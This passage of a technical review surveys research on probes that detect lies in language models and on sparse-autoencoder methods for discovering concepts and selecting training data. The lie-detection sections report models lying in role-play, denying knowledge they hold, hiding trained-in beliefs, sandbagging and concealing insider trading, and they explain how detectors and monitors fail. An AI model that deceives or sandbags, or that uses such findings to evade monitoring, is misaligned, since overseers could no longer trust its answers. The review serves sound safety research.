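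The new probe also trains on true and false statements, some of them negated, but it adds questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlates with obedience or likelihood. Its perfect score in the instruction test is therefore unsurprising. The results with characters are better evidence, because no characters appeared in its training data and its AUC stayed at 0.90 or above in all three models. However, these tests covered only yes-or-no questions about facts. Passing the three special tests also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so some cause of failure remains unidentified.

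Natarajan and colleagues found what looks like the same confusion in a more realistic setting. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company's reputation, gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The Goldowsky-Dill probe flagged this answer as deceptive. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

### Detecting the words of a denial

Other probes respond to wording. Natarajan and colleagues describe an early truth probe that misclassified negated versions of its own training statements. Training on negated statements can address this, but *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder case, from the part of Liars' Bench in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, and checking whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUC of 0.916 without using any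 activations.

Al Zami and colleagues built their detectors by having the model play deceptive and honest roles and taking the difference in means. One version, based on roles about knowledge and ignorance, flagged 88% of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

The researchers then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The three main role-based directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached about 0.73. Random directions probably score this high because the lies and honest replies answer different questions, so the activations also differ by topic.

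### Different lies, different signatures

Better training data might remove these confusions, but it won't produce a general lie detector if different kinds of lies have little in common. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) varied the type of lie, the layer and the probe. They trained probes on made-up claims, omissions and exaggerations, and tested the probes on lies that models told in other situations.

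On lies in which the model denied knowledge, five types of probe on Mistral Small 3.1 had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19. An AUC of 0.12 is far from random, since reversing the probe's scores would give 0.88. But someone monitoring a new kind of lie has no labels to show that the scores need reversing. Whether they do can even depend on the layer. In Llama, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained on contrasting instructions had an AUC of 0.109 on these lies at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Despite its high AUC, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at its normal threshold.

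A probe trained and tested on the same kind of denial scored much higher, at 0.94 to 0.95 on Mistral. But such a probe could have learned only to recognise denials, so its score doesn't show that the activations contain a clear sign of the lie.

More elaborate methods didn't close the gap. Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe with quadratic terms and one that separates truth from negation, but neither consistently improved the results. They also compared SAE features with raw activations on Gemma 2 27B and found almost the same average AUC across all their probes, at 0.51 for both on one harm-related dataset and 0.42 against 0.46 on denied knowledge.

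Training probes on several kinds of lies has given mixed results. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, training on the full mixture never gave the best result on any test set. But Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on every dataset except the one being tested averaged 0.850. Their mixture covered more varied situations, which may matter more than the number of kinds of lies.

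Yoo and Skapars (2026) propose another reason for poor transfer in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means that the test data differ from the training data). They trained probes on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two other kinds of deception, concealing insider trading in a report and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). An ordinary probe scored only 0.706 on insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

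They then described each activation by its position along the 100 main directions of variation in the training data, u₁ to u₁₀₀, and fitted a probe to a chosen subset S of them:

score = b + the sum of wᵢ(uᵢ · h) over the directions i in S

A search using labelled examples of the new lies chose about 15 directions for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging. The weights wᵢ still came from the role-play data alone, but the AUC rose to 0.929 and 0.832, respectively. Role-play deception therefore shares some signal with the other lies. The ordinary probe misses this signal because it relies on directions that work only for role-play.

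Developers don't have labelled examples of lies they don't yet know about, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction from its most extreme examples and rate how well it would generalise. A probe on the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the search with labels, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. Both results come from one small model and one training set.

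### Disagreement about the labels

A probe can also appear to fail because the test data is mislabeled. Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. Suppose one has learned to deny knowing the user's gender. It is lying only if it still has a belief about what that gender is. If it has merely learned a fixed response, a probe that detects no lie is correct. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

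They trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One reasons that the user is female and translates "I went" into French as "je suis allée", the feminine form. When the user asks directly, it denies having any information about their gender. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

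| Detector | Same base models, told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so part of its drop comes from a threshold that no longer fits. Cooney and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to imitate the gender secret. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was near chance even on these models, which suggests that it can't detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on them, so the extra training seems to have caused its drop.

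A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had kept only cases where the belief was visible in the reasoning. They acknowledge that this is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Any test set built this way leaves out the lies that nobody can detect.

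Labels are also unreliable for ordinary models. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure. When a stronger model reviewed the labels, about 25% changed. The team then fine-tuned whole models, instead of using probes, to report lies. These detectors reached an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies in their training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, so poor transfer is not limited to linear probes. Combining datasets didn't help.

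Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the "lies" may be reflexes, or explanations that a model invents because it has no access to the real cause of its answer. Role-play is the most difficult case. They add that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in character, and so not be lying. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count such replies as lies because users receive the same false information. Their definition suits a company that wants to protect users from falsehoods, but it doesn't help determine whether a model is hiding something.

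### The case for narrower probes

If lies differ this much, a separate probe for each kind may work better. Natarajan and colleagues wrote contrasting instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and outright lying, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an average AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.721 for the best single replacement. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

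The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its test score. Two checks suggest that some of the gain is real. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each type, the probe for that type beat the Goldowsky-Dill probe in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only eight. Many of the 16 probes gave very similar scores, so they probably detect fewer than 16 different things.

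Much of the gain also comes from one dataset, where the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. It includes many spokesperson roles like the Boeing example, in which the original probe flags true statements because they break the instructions. The new probe may have done better there because it avoided this confusion, rather than because that kind of lie needs its own detector. Von Klinski and colleagues' results support this explanation, since one probe worked for all 15 characters after they fixed the training data.

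Al Zami and colleagues offer a clearer example of a narrow probe that works. To detect when a model falsely denies knowing something, they compared questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, inserting the same denial after each. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials with identical wording, scoring 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, clearly above random directions. It only narrowly beat random directions on Qwen, and it failed on a small sample from Gemma. When Gemma lied because it was instructed to deceive, the direction scored 0.277, so it can do worse than guessing on kinds of lies it wasn't built to detect.

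The *aletheia retrospective*, the research group EleutherAI's account of a lie-detection competition in July 2026, also favours using several narrow probes. All five linear probes the team tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The team suggests using probes to detect simpler properties, such as whether a reply is inaccurate or whether the model changed its mind, and passing suspicious replies to other detectors.

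Running many probes takes little compute, but their false alarms add up. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Keeping the total near 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06% of honest replies, and each would then miss more lies. A company that knows which kind of deception it is looking for can avoid this problem by using only the matching probe, but an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't tell which probe to choose.

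### How much weight a probe can bear

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one of several tools for finding problems, from a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope far out of reach. Across 31 models told to lie, detectors were more accurate on more capable models, but even on the large model GLM 5.1, the best detector that didn't use written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

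At strict thresholds, an alarm from a lie detector is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed each detector to flag 1% of the honest answers in a dataset, the best combination of detector and model caught 47% of lies on average. If 10% of a model's answers were lies, an alarm from that detector would raise the probability of a lie from 10% to 84%, but no alarm would lower it only to about 6%. The 84% figure depends on setting the threshold with representative honest answers. If the detector actually flagged 10% of honest answers, only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

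Methods that read the text currently detect many lies better than probes do. In the July competition, the three standard probes averaged 0.57 to 0.64, while a standard language-model judge averaged 0.76. EleutherAI improved the judge to 0.93, and to 0.95 by adding the suspect model's own verdict and, in some cases, a probe. A judge works best when a lie contradicts a fact it can check. Other probes can also outperform the standard three. On eight of the competition's later test sets, a probe that Al Zami and colleagues built from contrasting instructions averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth among 30 entries.

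A model's written reasoning can show an intention that neither its answer nor a fact check reveals. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading this reasoning. But models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. This makes a reliable probe more valuable but also harder to test, because Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to establish what their models believed.

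## Can sparse features reveal patterns nobody was looking for?

Building a lie detector requires labelled lies, so its builders must know what they are looking for. With many practical questions, people don't yet know which concept to look for. An editor may want to know what makes people click on a headline, or a developer how a new model's answers differ from those of its rivals. The answer in each case is a concept, and they can't label examples of it until they have thought of it.

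Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even though they may lose to simple baselines at acting on known ones. Detection, steering and unlearning start from a concept the user names, whereas discovery produces the concept as its output. A concept counts as unknown here if the user doesn't know that it matters to the question being studied. For example, an editor knows what surprise is, and a language model represents it too, but the editor may not know that surprise predicts clicks.

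### Why a labelled probe can't do the same job

An editor could train a dense probe to predict clicks. It might predict them well, but it would be a single direction that adds together everything that goes with clicks, such as surprise, video and the absence of a question, so the editor would still have to separate the concepts. The editor could instead train one probe per concept, but that requires a list of concepts and labelled examples of each. An SAE provides such a list before anyone asks the question, so the editor only has to find out which of its features go with clicks.

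A feature's mistakes also do less damage in discovery than in monitoring. If a feature misses half of the headlines that express surprise, a monitor that relies on it misses them too. But an editor who gets the idea to look at surprise from that feature can test the idea on the headlines without using the feature.

Peng and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's research on how a model writes a rhyming couplet. Right after a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, although the word appears only at the end of the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

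The distinction fits most of the earlier classification results, but not all. Rakuten's SAE probes seem to have had an advantage on a known concept, personal information, when trained on synthetic examples, and a method called SHIFT uses features to remove a known bias from a classifier. Conversely, an ordinary probe exposed the same dataset flaws as an SAE. Some projects involve both kinds of task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes using SAE features to find unknown cues of AI-written text, then building strong classifiers from them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs sometimes succeed on known concepts, so their claim is about comparative advantage.

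### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a discovery method called HypotheSAEs, which is also a leading example in the position paper by the same five authors. One of the HypotheSAEs datasets comes from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article. The task is to find what distinguishes the headline that got more clicks. The researchers used 8,800 headline pairs for training and kept 4,400 for the final test.

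The researchers first turn each headline into a text embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole headline. They then train a small SAE of roughly a thousand features on these embeddings, without using the clicks.

The second step selects features that predict clicks. It fits a regression with a weight βᵢ for each feature and minimises

prediction error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₘ|)

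The researchers adjust λ until exactly 20 features have a weight other than zero.

In the third step, the researchers give a language model (GPT-4o) ten headlines on which a feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and the model proposes a concept that separates them. The weak examples are harder to tell apart from the strong ones than random headlines would be, so a vague label is less likely to separate the two groups. The researchers generate three labels per feature, check each on 200 headlines and keep the most accurate. One of the resulting labels is "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared".

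Since the hypothesis is the label and not the feature, the label has to predict clicks too. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active, Ẑ be 1 when a text fits the label, and Y be the target, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The separation score S(Z) is the difference between the average Y when Z is 1 and when Z is 0. Movva and colleagues prove that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

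Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. So an accurate label for a predictive feature is also predictive.

At realistic values, however, the bound guarantees little. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.84, about the average accuracy of the labels, and the feature and the label each apply to 5% of texts. The right-hand side is then 0.16/0.95, or about 0.17. The bound therefore guarantees that a label has some predictive value only if its feature's separation score is above 0.17, and only one of the confirmed headline hypotheses scored that high.

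To test the labels themselves, a second language model therefore marks which of the held-out headlines fit each of the 20 descriptions, and a regression on all 20 at once shows which still predict clicks. Because there are 20 tests, the p-value threshold for each is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and 15 descriptions met it. Headlines that referred to surprise tended to get more clicks (a separation of 0.16), while those that asked the reader a direct question (−0.12) or mentioned actions that help a community (−0.16) tended to get fewer.

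These effects are weak. Single hypotheses had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, and all 20 together reached 0.69. Upworthy's random assignment shows that the choice of headline affected clicks, but not that surprise was the cause, since surprising headlines may also differ from others in other ways.

### How much the SAE adds

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods, each limited to 20 hypotheses per dataset. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the target and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it directly for hypotheses. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed the held-out test and the cost of one run on the speeches.

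| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Congressional speeches and party | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs had 45 of its 60 hypotheses confirmed, compared with 24 for the best alternative. Its lead was large on headlines but small on restaurant reviews, where HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better. However, HypoGeniC did so with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which only restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

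The researchers also built synthetic tasks in which the target depended on 5 or 15 known topics. On three tasks, HypotheSAEs matched these topics with an average F1 of 0.58, 0.47 and 0.67, compared with 0.48, 0.40 and 0.65 for BERTopic, the best baseline. The smallest lead is 0.02, although the abstract reports a lead of at least 0.06.

A further experiment comes close to testing whether a probe could replace the SAE. The researchers left out the SAE and interpreted either 20 entries of the embedding or 20 neurons trained to predict the target. The best of these versions produced 30 confirmed hypotheses out of 60, and its labels had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.84 with the SAE. Its overall predictions were only slightly worse. The SAE mainly added separate concepts that a language model could name accurately, which fits Peng and colleagues' argument.

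Many of the findings were also new. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues added to the regression 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. Of the 33 significant hypotheses, 28 still added information. All 15 hypotheses about headlines remained significant when the regression included five hypotheses from an earlier study that had used a language model.

The comparison is dated because its baselines relied on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Current models are far more capable, so asking one directly for hypotheses might now work much better.

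### Comparing what models write

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reuses an existing SAE instead of training a new one for each dataset. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and the SAE on its layer 50 measures how strongly each of 65,536 features activates at every token. Taking each feature's maximum over the tokens produces one vector per text, which the paper calls an SAE embedding. The text can come from any model or person, because the aim is to describe the text, not the reader.

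One method compares two datasets by calculating the share of texts in each dataset that activate a given feature, then subtracting one share from the other. A language model relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and summarises them in at most ten hypotheses. A language-model judge then checks every text for each hypothesised property.

When the true difference was known, such as a film's genre or the tone of an answer, the top five features scored 0.75 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 means "related" and 1 means "the same". Some matches were indirect. In an earlier write-up, the project's lead authors, Nick and Lily, list the top features for answers written in an "organized" tone. One is labeled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms", probably because it responded to the letter Q in question-and-answer formats. They conclude that users need to read the texts as well as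 the labels.

The best-known finding comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared the answers of Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, with those of nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok 4 clarified ambiguities most often, and the share of its answers that did so was 20 percentage points higher than the next-highest model's. One prompt was a riddle in which eggs were added to and removed from a carton, and the final question was how many had left "the basket". Grok 4 pointed out that there had been no basket earlier in the riddle and gave a separate answer for each possible meaning.

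Their baseline was a language model that read pairs of answers and proposed differences. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences in frequency, and the language model used two to eight times as many tokens. According to Nick and Lily, comparing three models with their rivals took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25.3 million without it. The SAE used fewer tokens mostly because its results can be reused, whereas the language model has to read all the answers again for each comparison. The larger differences in frequency are harder to interpret, because the language model tended to propose broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while the SAE found specific habits such as asking a clarifying question, which are easier to count but don't necessarily matter more.

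An SAE can also reveal only the differences it has features for. Jiang and colleagues had labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, removed many features related to harmful content. Someone using this SAE to look for unexpected harmful behaviour could miss it.

### Correlations, clusters and search

The same embeddings can show which concepts occur together. If p(i) is the share of texts in which feature i is active and p(i, j) is the share in which both i and j are, Jiang and colleagues measure

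NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

One method gives each pair of SAE features a score, which is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. It keeps high-scoring pairs whose labels have little in common, which excludes obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet". In a test, researchers mixed ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only in some orderings of the texts.

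With two billion possible pairs, false leads are common. Nick and Lily say candidate pairs often result from a bad label or a single token that activates both features, so a person has to inspect them.

One pair came from a sample of 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answer, because many answers to maths problems contained "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this correlation. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training data. Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied five characteristics, and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase too. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it, sometimes even when the problem was about programming.

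The main advantage of sparse features for clustering is control over which properties of the texts determine the groups. Dense embeddings group solutions to school maths problems by content, such as money or time. When Jiang and colleagues kept only features related to reasoning, the groups reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". But these groups were less distinct. Given only the descriptions of three groups, a judge assigned an average of 68% of texts to the right group, compared with 78% for dense embeddings. Both methods failed to recover the known sentiment and emotion labels of short Twitter messages.

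The fourth task, retrieval, is a success on known concepts, because the user states the property in advance. Across six collections of 10,000 texts each, SAE embeddings generally matched or beat the baselines at finding texts with a requested property, and did best on material similar to the chats the SAE was trained on. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding returned a text about such loops, while the SAE embedding returned a text that repeated the same words. Combining the SAE with the strongest baseline worked better than either alone.

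### When "good reasoning" means a finished answer

A feature can separate two groups of texts for a reason that has little to do with the groups' labels. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 solutions a model wrote during reinforcement learning. They labeled the 1,000 with high rewards "good reasoning" and the 1,000 with low rewards "bad reasoning". They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on these texts and looked for features that separate the two groups.

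They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its group and b its average distance to the texts in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is close to 0 when the groups overlap completely and close to 1 when they are compact and far apart. It was 0.005 with all the features and rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected them into a simpler space. A plot of the selected features shows two clean clusters, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the SAE had found features of good reasoning.

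Part of the increase is an effect of selection, since the researchers picked features that separate these texts and then measured separation on the same texts. They also checked what simpler methods could do:

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without numbers or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
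| Length only | 0.60 |

On held-out texts, the word-based classifier scored 0.75. The final answer was boxed in 99% of the good solutions but only 69% of the bad ones. The good solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453. A model that runs out of space before finishing gets a low reward no matter how well it was reasoning. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete.

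The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Removing the answer formatting barely affected the word-based classifier, so the groups must also differ in other wording, perhaps because they contain different problems. The 0.70 for the three structural cues is also uncertain, with a spread of 0.20 between test rounds. Even so, a classifier without access to activations could tell the groups apart, so the clusters are not evidence that the features represent reasoning. No single feature in a general-purpose SAE for the same model met the selection threshold.

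### What a discovered feature has to survive

A search through a large dictionary will almost certainly find some features that match a target by chance. If none of 16,384 features had any relation to the target, about 164 would still pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Movva and colleagues do, or by selecting features on one part of the data and testing them on another. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues more generally that a method that generates many hypotheses needs statistical tests on the same scale.

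Fresh data wouldn't have exposed the problem with the reasoning features, though. Complete solutions earn higher rewards in any new sample from the same source, so a feature that tracks completeness would pass the test again. To rule out this problem, researchers would have to compare good and bad solutions that are all complete and of similar length, or include length and completeness in the regression that selects the features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds the second option to HypotheSAEs. The researcher lists the known influences, and the method selects features that predict the target beyond them. The method accounts only for influences the researcher thought to list, so discovery still depends on knowing the data well.

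The way researchers rank features can also produce misleading results. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), ranking features by how often they were active returned only features whose top token was "the". Ranking them by selectivity returned features whose top tokens appeared 3 to 29 times in new text, too rarely to test. Labels need checking too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, gives an example in which a plausible label linked a feature to a pattern at one end of the protein chain, but the feature was also active at the other end. The paper's remedy is to derive a falsifiable prediction from each label.

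A feature that passes all these checks reliably correlates with the target, which is enough for an editor who wants to predict clicks but not for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

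They prove that this is a general problem. Ordinary prompts show a model's response only to the combinations of activations they produce, while an edit can move the activations in a direction that never varies across those prompts. Two models could therefore behave identically on every observed prompt but react to the edit in opposite ways. Computing the gradient solves this because it gives the model's sensitivity to a small change in each entry of the activation. When deleting a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for correlation.

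### From features to scientific findings

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* takes a hypothesis from a model's features and tests it on new patients. The model, Pleiades, is a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, using data from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

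Goodfire trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients to find which features the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all closely tracked DNA fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in the chemical marks, but not to fragment length.

The researchers then tested the idea with a simple classifier that didn't use the large model. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept 11 of these 2,478 candidates. This classifier reached an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Classifiers based on the chemical marks and on the cells the DNA came from scored only 0.55 and 0.54, but combining all three kinds of measurement raised the AUC to 0.84. Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't simply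 detect any degenerative brain disease.

With only 25 people, these results are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length alone is 0.56 to 0.95, which overlaps widely with the intervals for chemical marks alone and cell types alone. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected, and that only laboratory work can establish a biological cause. Fragment length was also not a complete surprise, because the team had already trained a probe for it. The probe showed that Pleiades represents both length and chemical marks, and the SAE analysis showed which of the two the classifier mainly used. Goodfire describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage", choosing which of many possible leads to test first.

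Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search in *Glyph*, using data from 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They trained SAEs on embeddings of the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results, then tested 4,285 features against 141 diseases that appeared one to four years later. Of these 604,185 combinations, about 30,000 would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance, so they divided the threshold by the number of tests. This left 4,463 associations, involving 397 features. They then repeated the tests on patients not included in the search, and confirmed 69% of the associations in one group and 74% in a second, larger group at another site. At a third site, in another state, they tested only the features from scans and reports and confirmed 55% of the associations.

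Many of these findings were already known, which is reassuring about the method. For example, a feature for cirrhosis predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. A more promising result is that nearly half of the scan features linked to later disease weren't consistently mentioned in radiologists' reports. Holland and colleagues also compared their ten best features for each disease with ten markers from published research. The features' associations held up in new patients in 65% of cases, compared with 41% for the published markers. However, the researchers had chosen the 141 diseases because the embeddings predicted them well, which favours the features.

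Once an SAE feature has revealed a concept, a supervised classifier may detect that concept more accurately, a pattern Peng and colleagues describe. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, reported a feature that responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, the feature gave a clear signal on some genomes and a noisy one on others. Its average correlation with the true labels was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations.

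Features also can't reveal what the underlying model hasn't learned. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined two models of gene activity in single cells. Their features matched known groups of genes that work together. But in a comparison with experiments that suppressed individual genes, the features responded specifically to the expected targets for only 3 of 48 regulatory genes. Adding data from more tissues raised this to 5. Kendiukhov attributes the low numbers to the models, which seem to have learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which.

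## Can internal features choose better training data?

Features that show what a dataset contains can also help researchers choose which parts of it to train on. Coverage methods choose a small set of examples in which many features appear, including rare ones. Screening methods score each example by how far it would push a model towards an unwanted trait, such as flattery, and remove the highest-scoring ones. Most of the detailed evidence on coverage comes from image models, while the work on screening concerns language models.

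### Choosing examples that cover many concepts

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, run each candidate image through an existing image model and an SAE with 16,384 features. They record each feature's maximum strength anywhere in the image. If s₁ to sₘ are the total strengths of the m features over all the chosen images, the set scores

F = log(1 + s₁) + log(1 + s₂) + … + log(1 + sₘ)

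Because of the logarithm, each further example of the same concept adds less to F. Raising a feature's total from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the image that increases F most, until it reaches the budget. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the highest possible F, but a high F doesn't guarantee an accurate model.

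Here is a toy set of five photographs with a budget of two:

| Image | Bird | Branch | Hand | Lens flare | Gain, first pick | Gain, second pick | Second pick, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | chosen | chosen |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.48 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.32 | 1.70 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

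The algorithm picks A first. A rule based on total strength would pick B next, but B now adds only 0.97 because A already covers birds and branches. E adds the most because it has a lens flare that appears in no other image.

A lens flare is probably an accident, and a model would learn little from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also credit an image with the features of other images that have it among their nearest neighbours. Suppose each image in the toy set adds half of its feature strengths to those of its single nearest neighbour. A and B then add to each other's strengths, as do C and D, but no image adds to E's. C now adds 1.76, more than E, so the algorithm chooses A and C.

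### Accuracy at each budget

Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the selected images and compared their method with ten others, including random selection, K-Center (which spreads its choices evenly through the space of activations) and several methods that favour difficult examples. They also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on subsets of a dataset of 12 million pairs and compared their method with seven baselines. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent for random selection, the best baseline (which may be random selection) and the SAE method.

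| Test | 10% of data | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (NABirds) | 35.6 / 39.7 / 42.9 | 55.3 / 57.7 / 59.4 | 64.9 / 66.6 / 67.4 | 73.3 / 74.7 / 75.2 | 77.1 / 78.5 / 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 21.9 / 26.0 / 23.9 | 45.2 / 50.9 / 53.4 | 63.1 / 63.9 / 65.3 | 78.0 / 78.0 / 78.8 | 83.7 / 84.6 / 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 52.3 / 61.0 / 68.6 | 66.2 / 68.3 / 72.7 | 67.5 / 70.4 / 77.9 | 68.8 / 79.4 / 79.3 | 79.1 / 79.1 / 79.8 | 80.1 |
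| Misleading correlations (Spawrious) | 63.8 / 74.6 / 74.3 | 67.4 / 74.3 / 73.5 | 72.6 / 76.7 / 74.7 | 68.8 / 75.3 / 72.3 | 69.5 / 76.7 / 73.8 | 76.3 |
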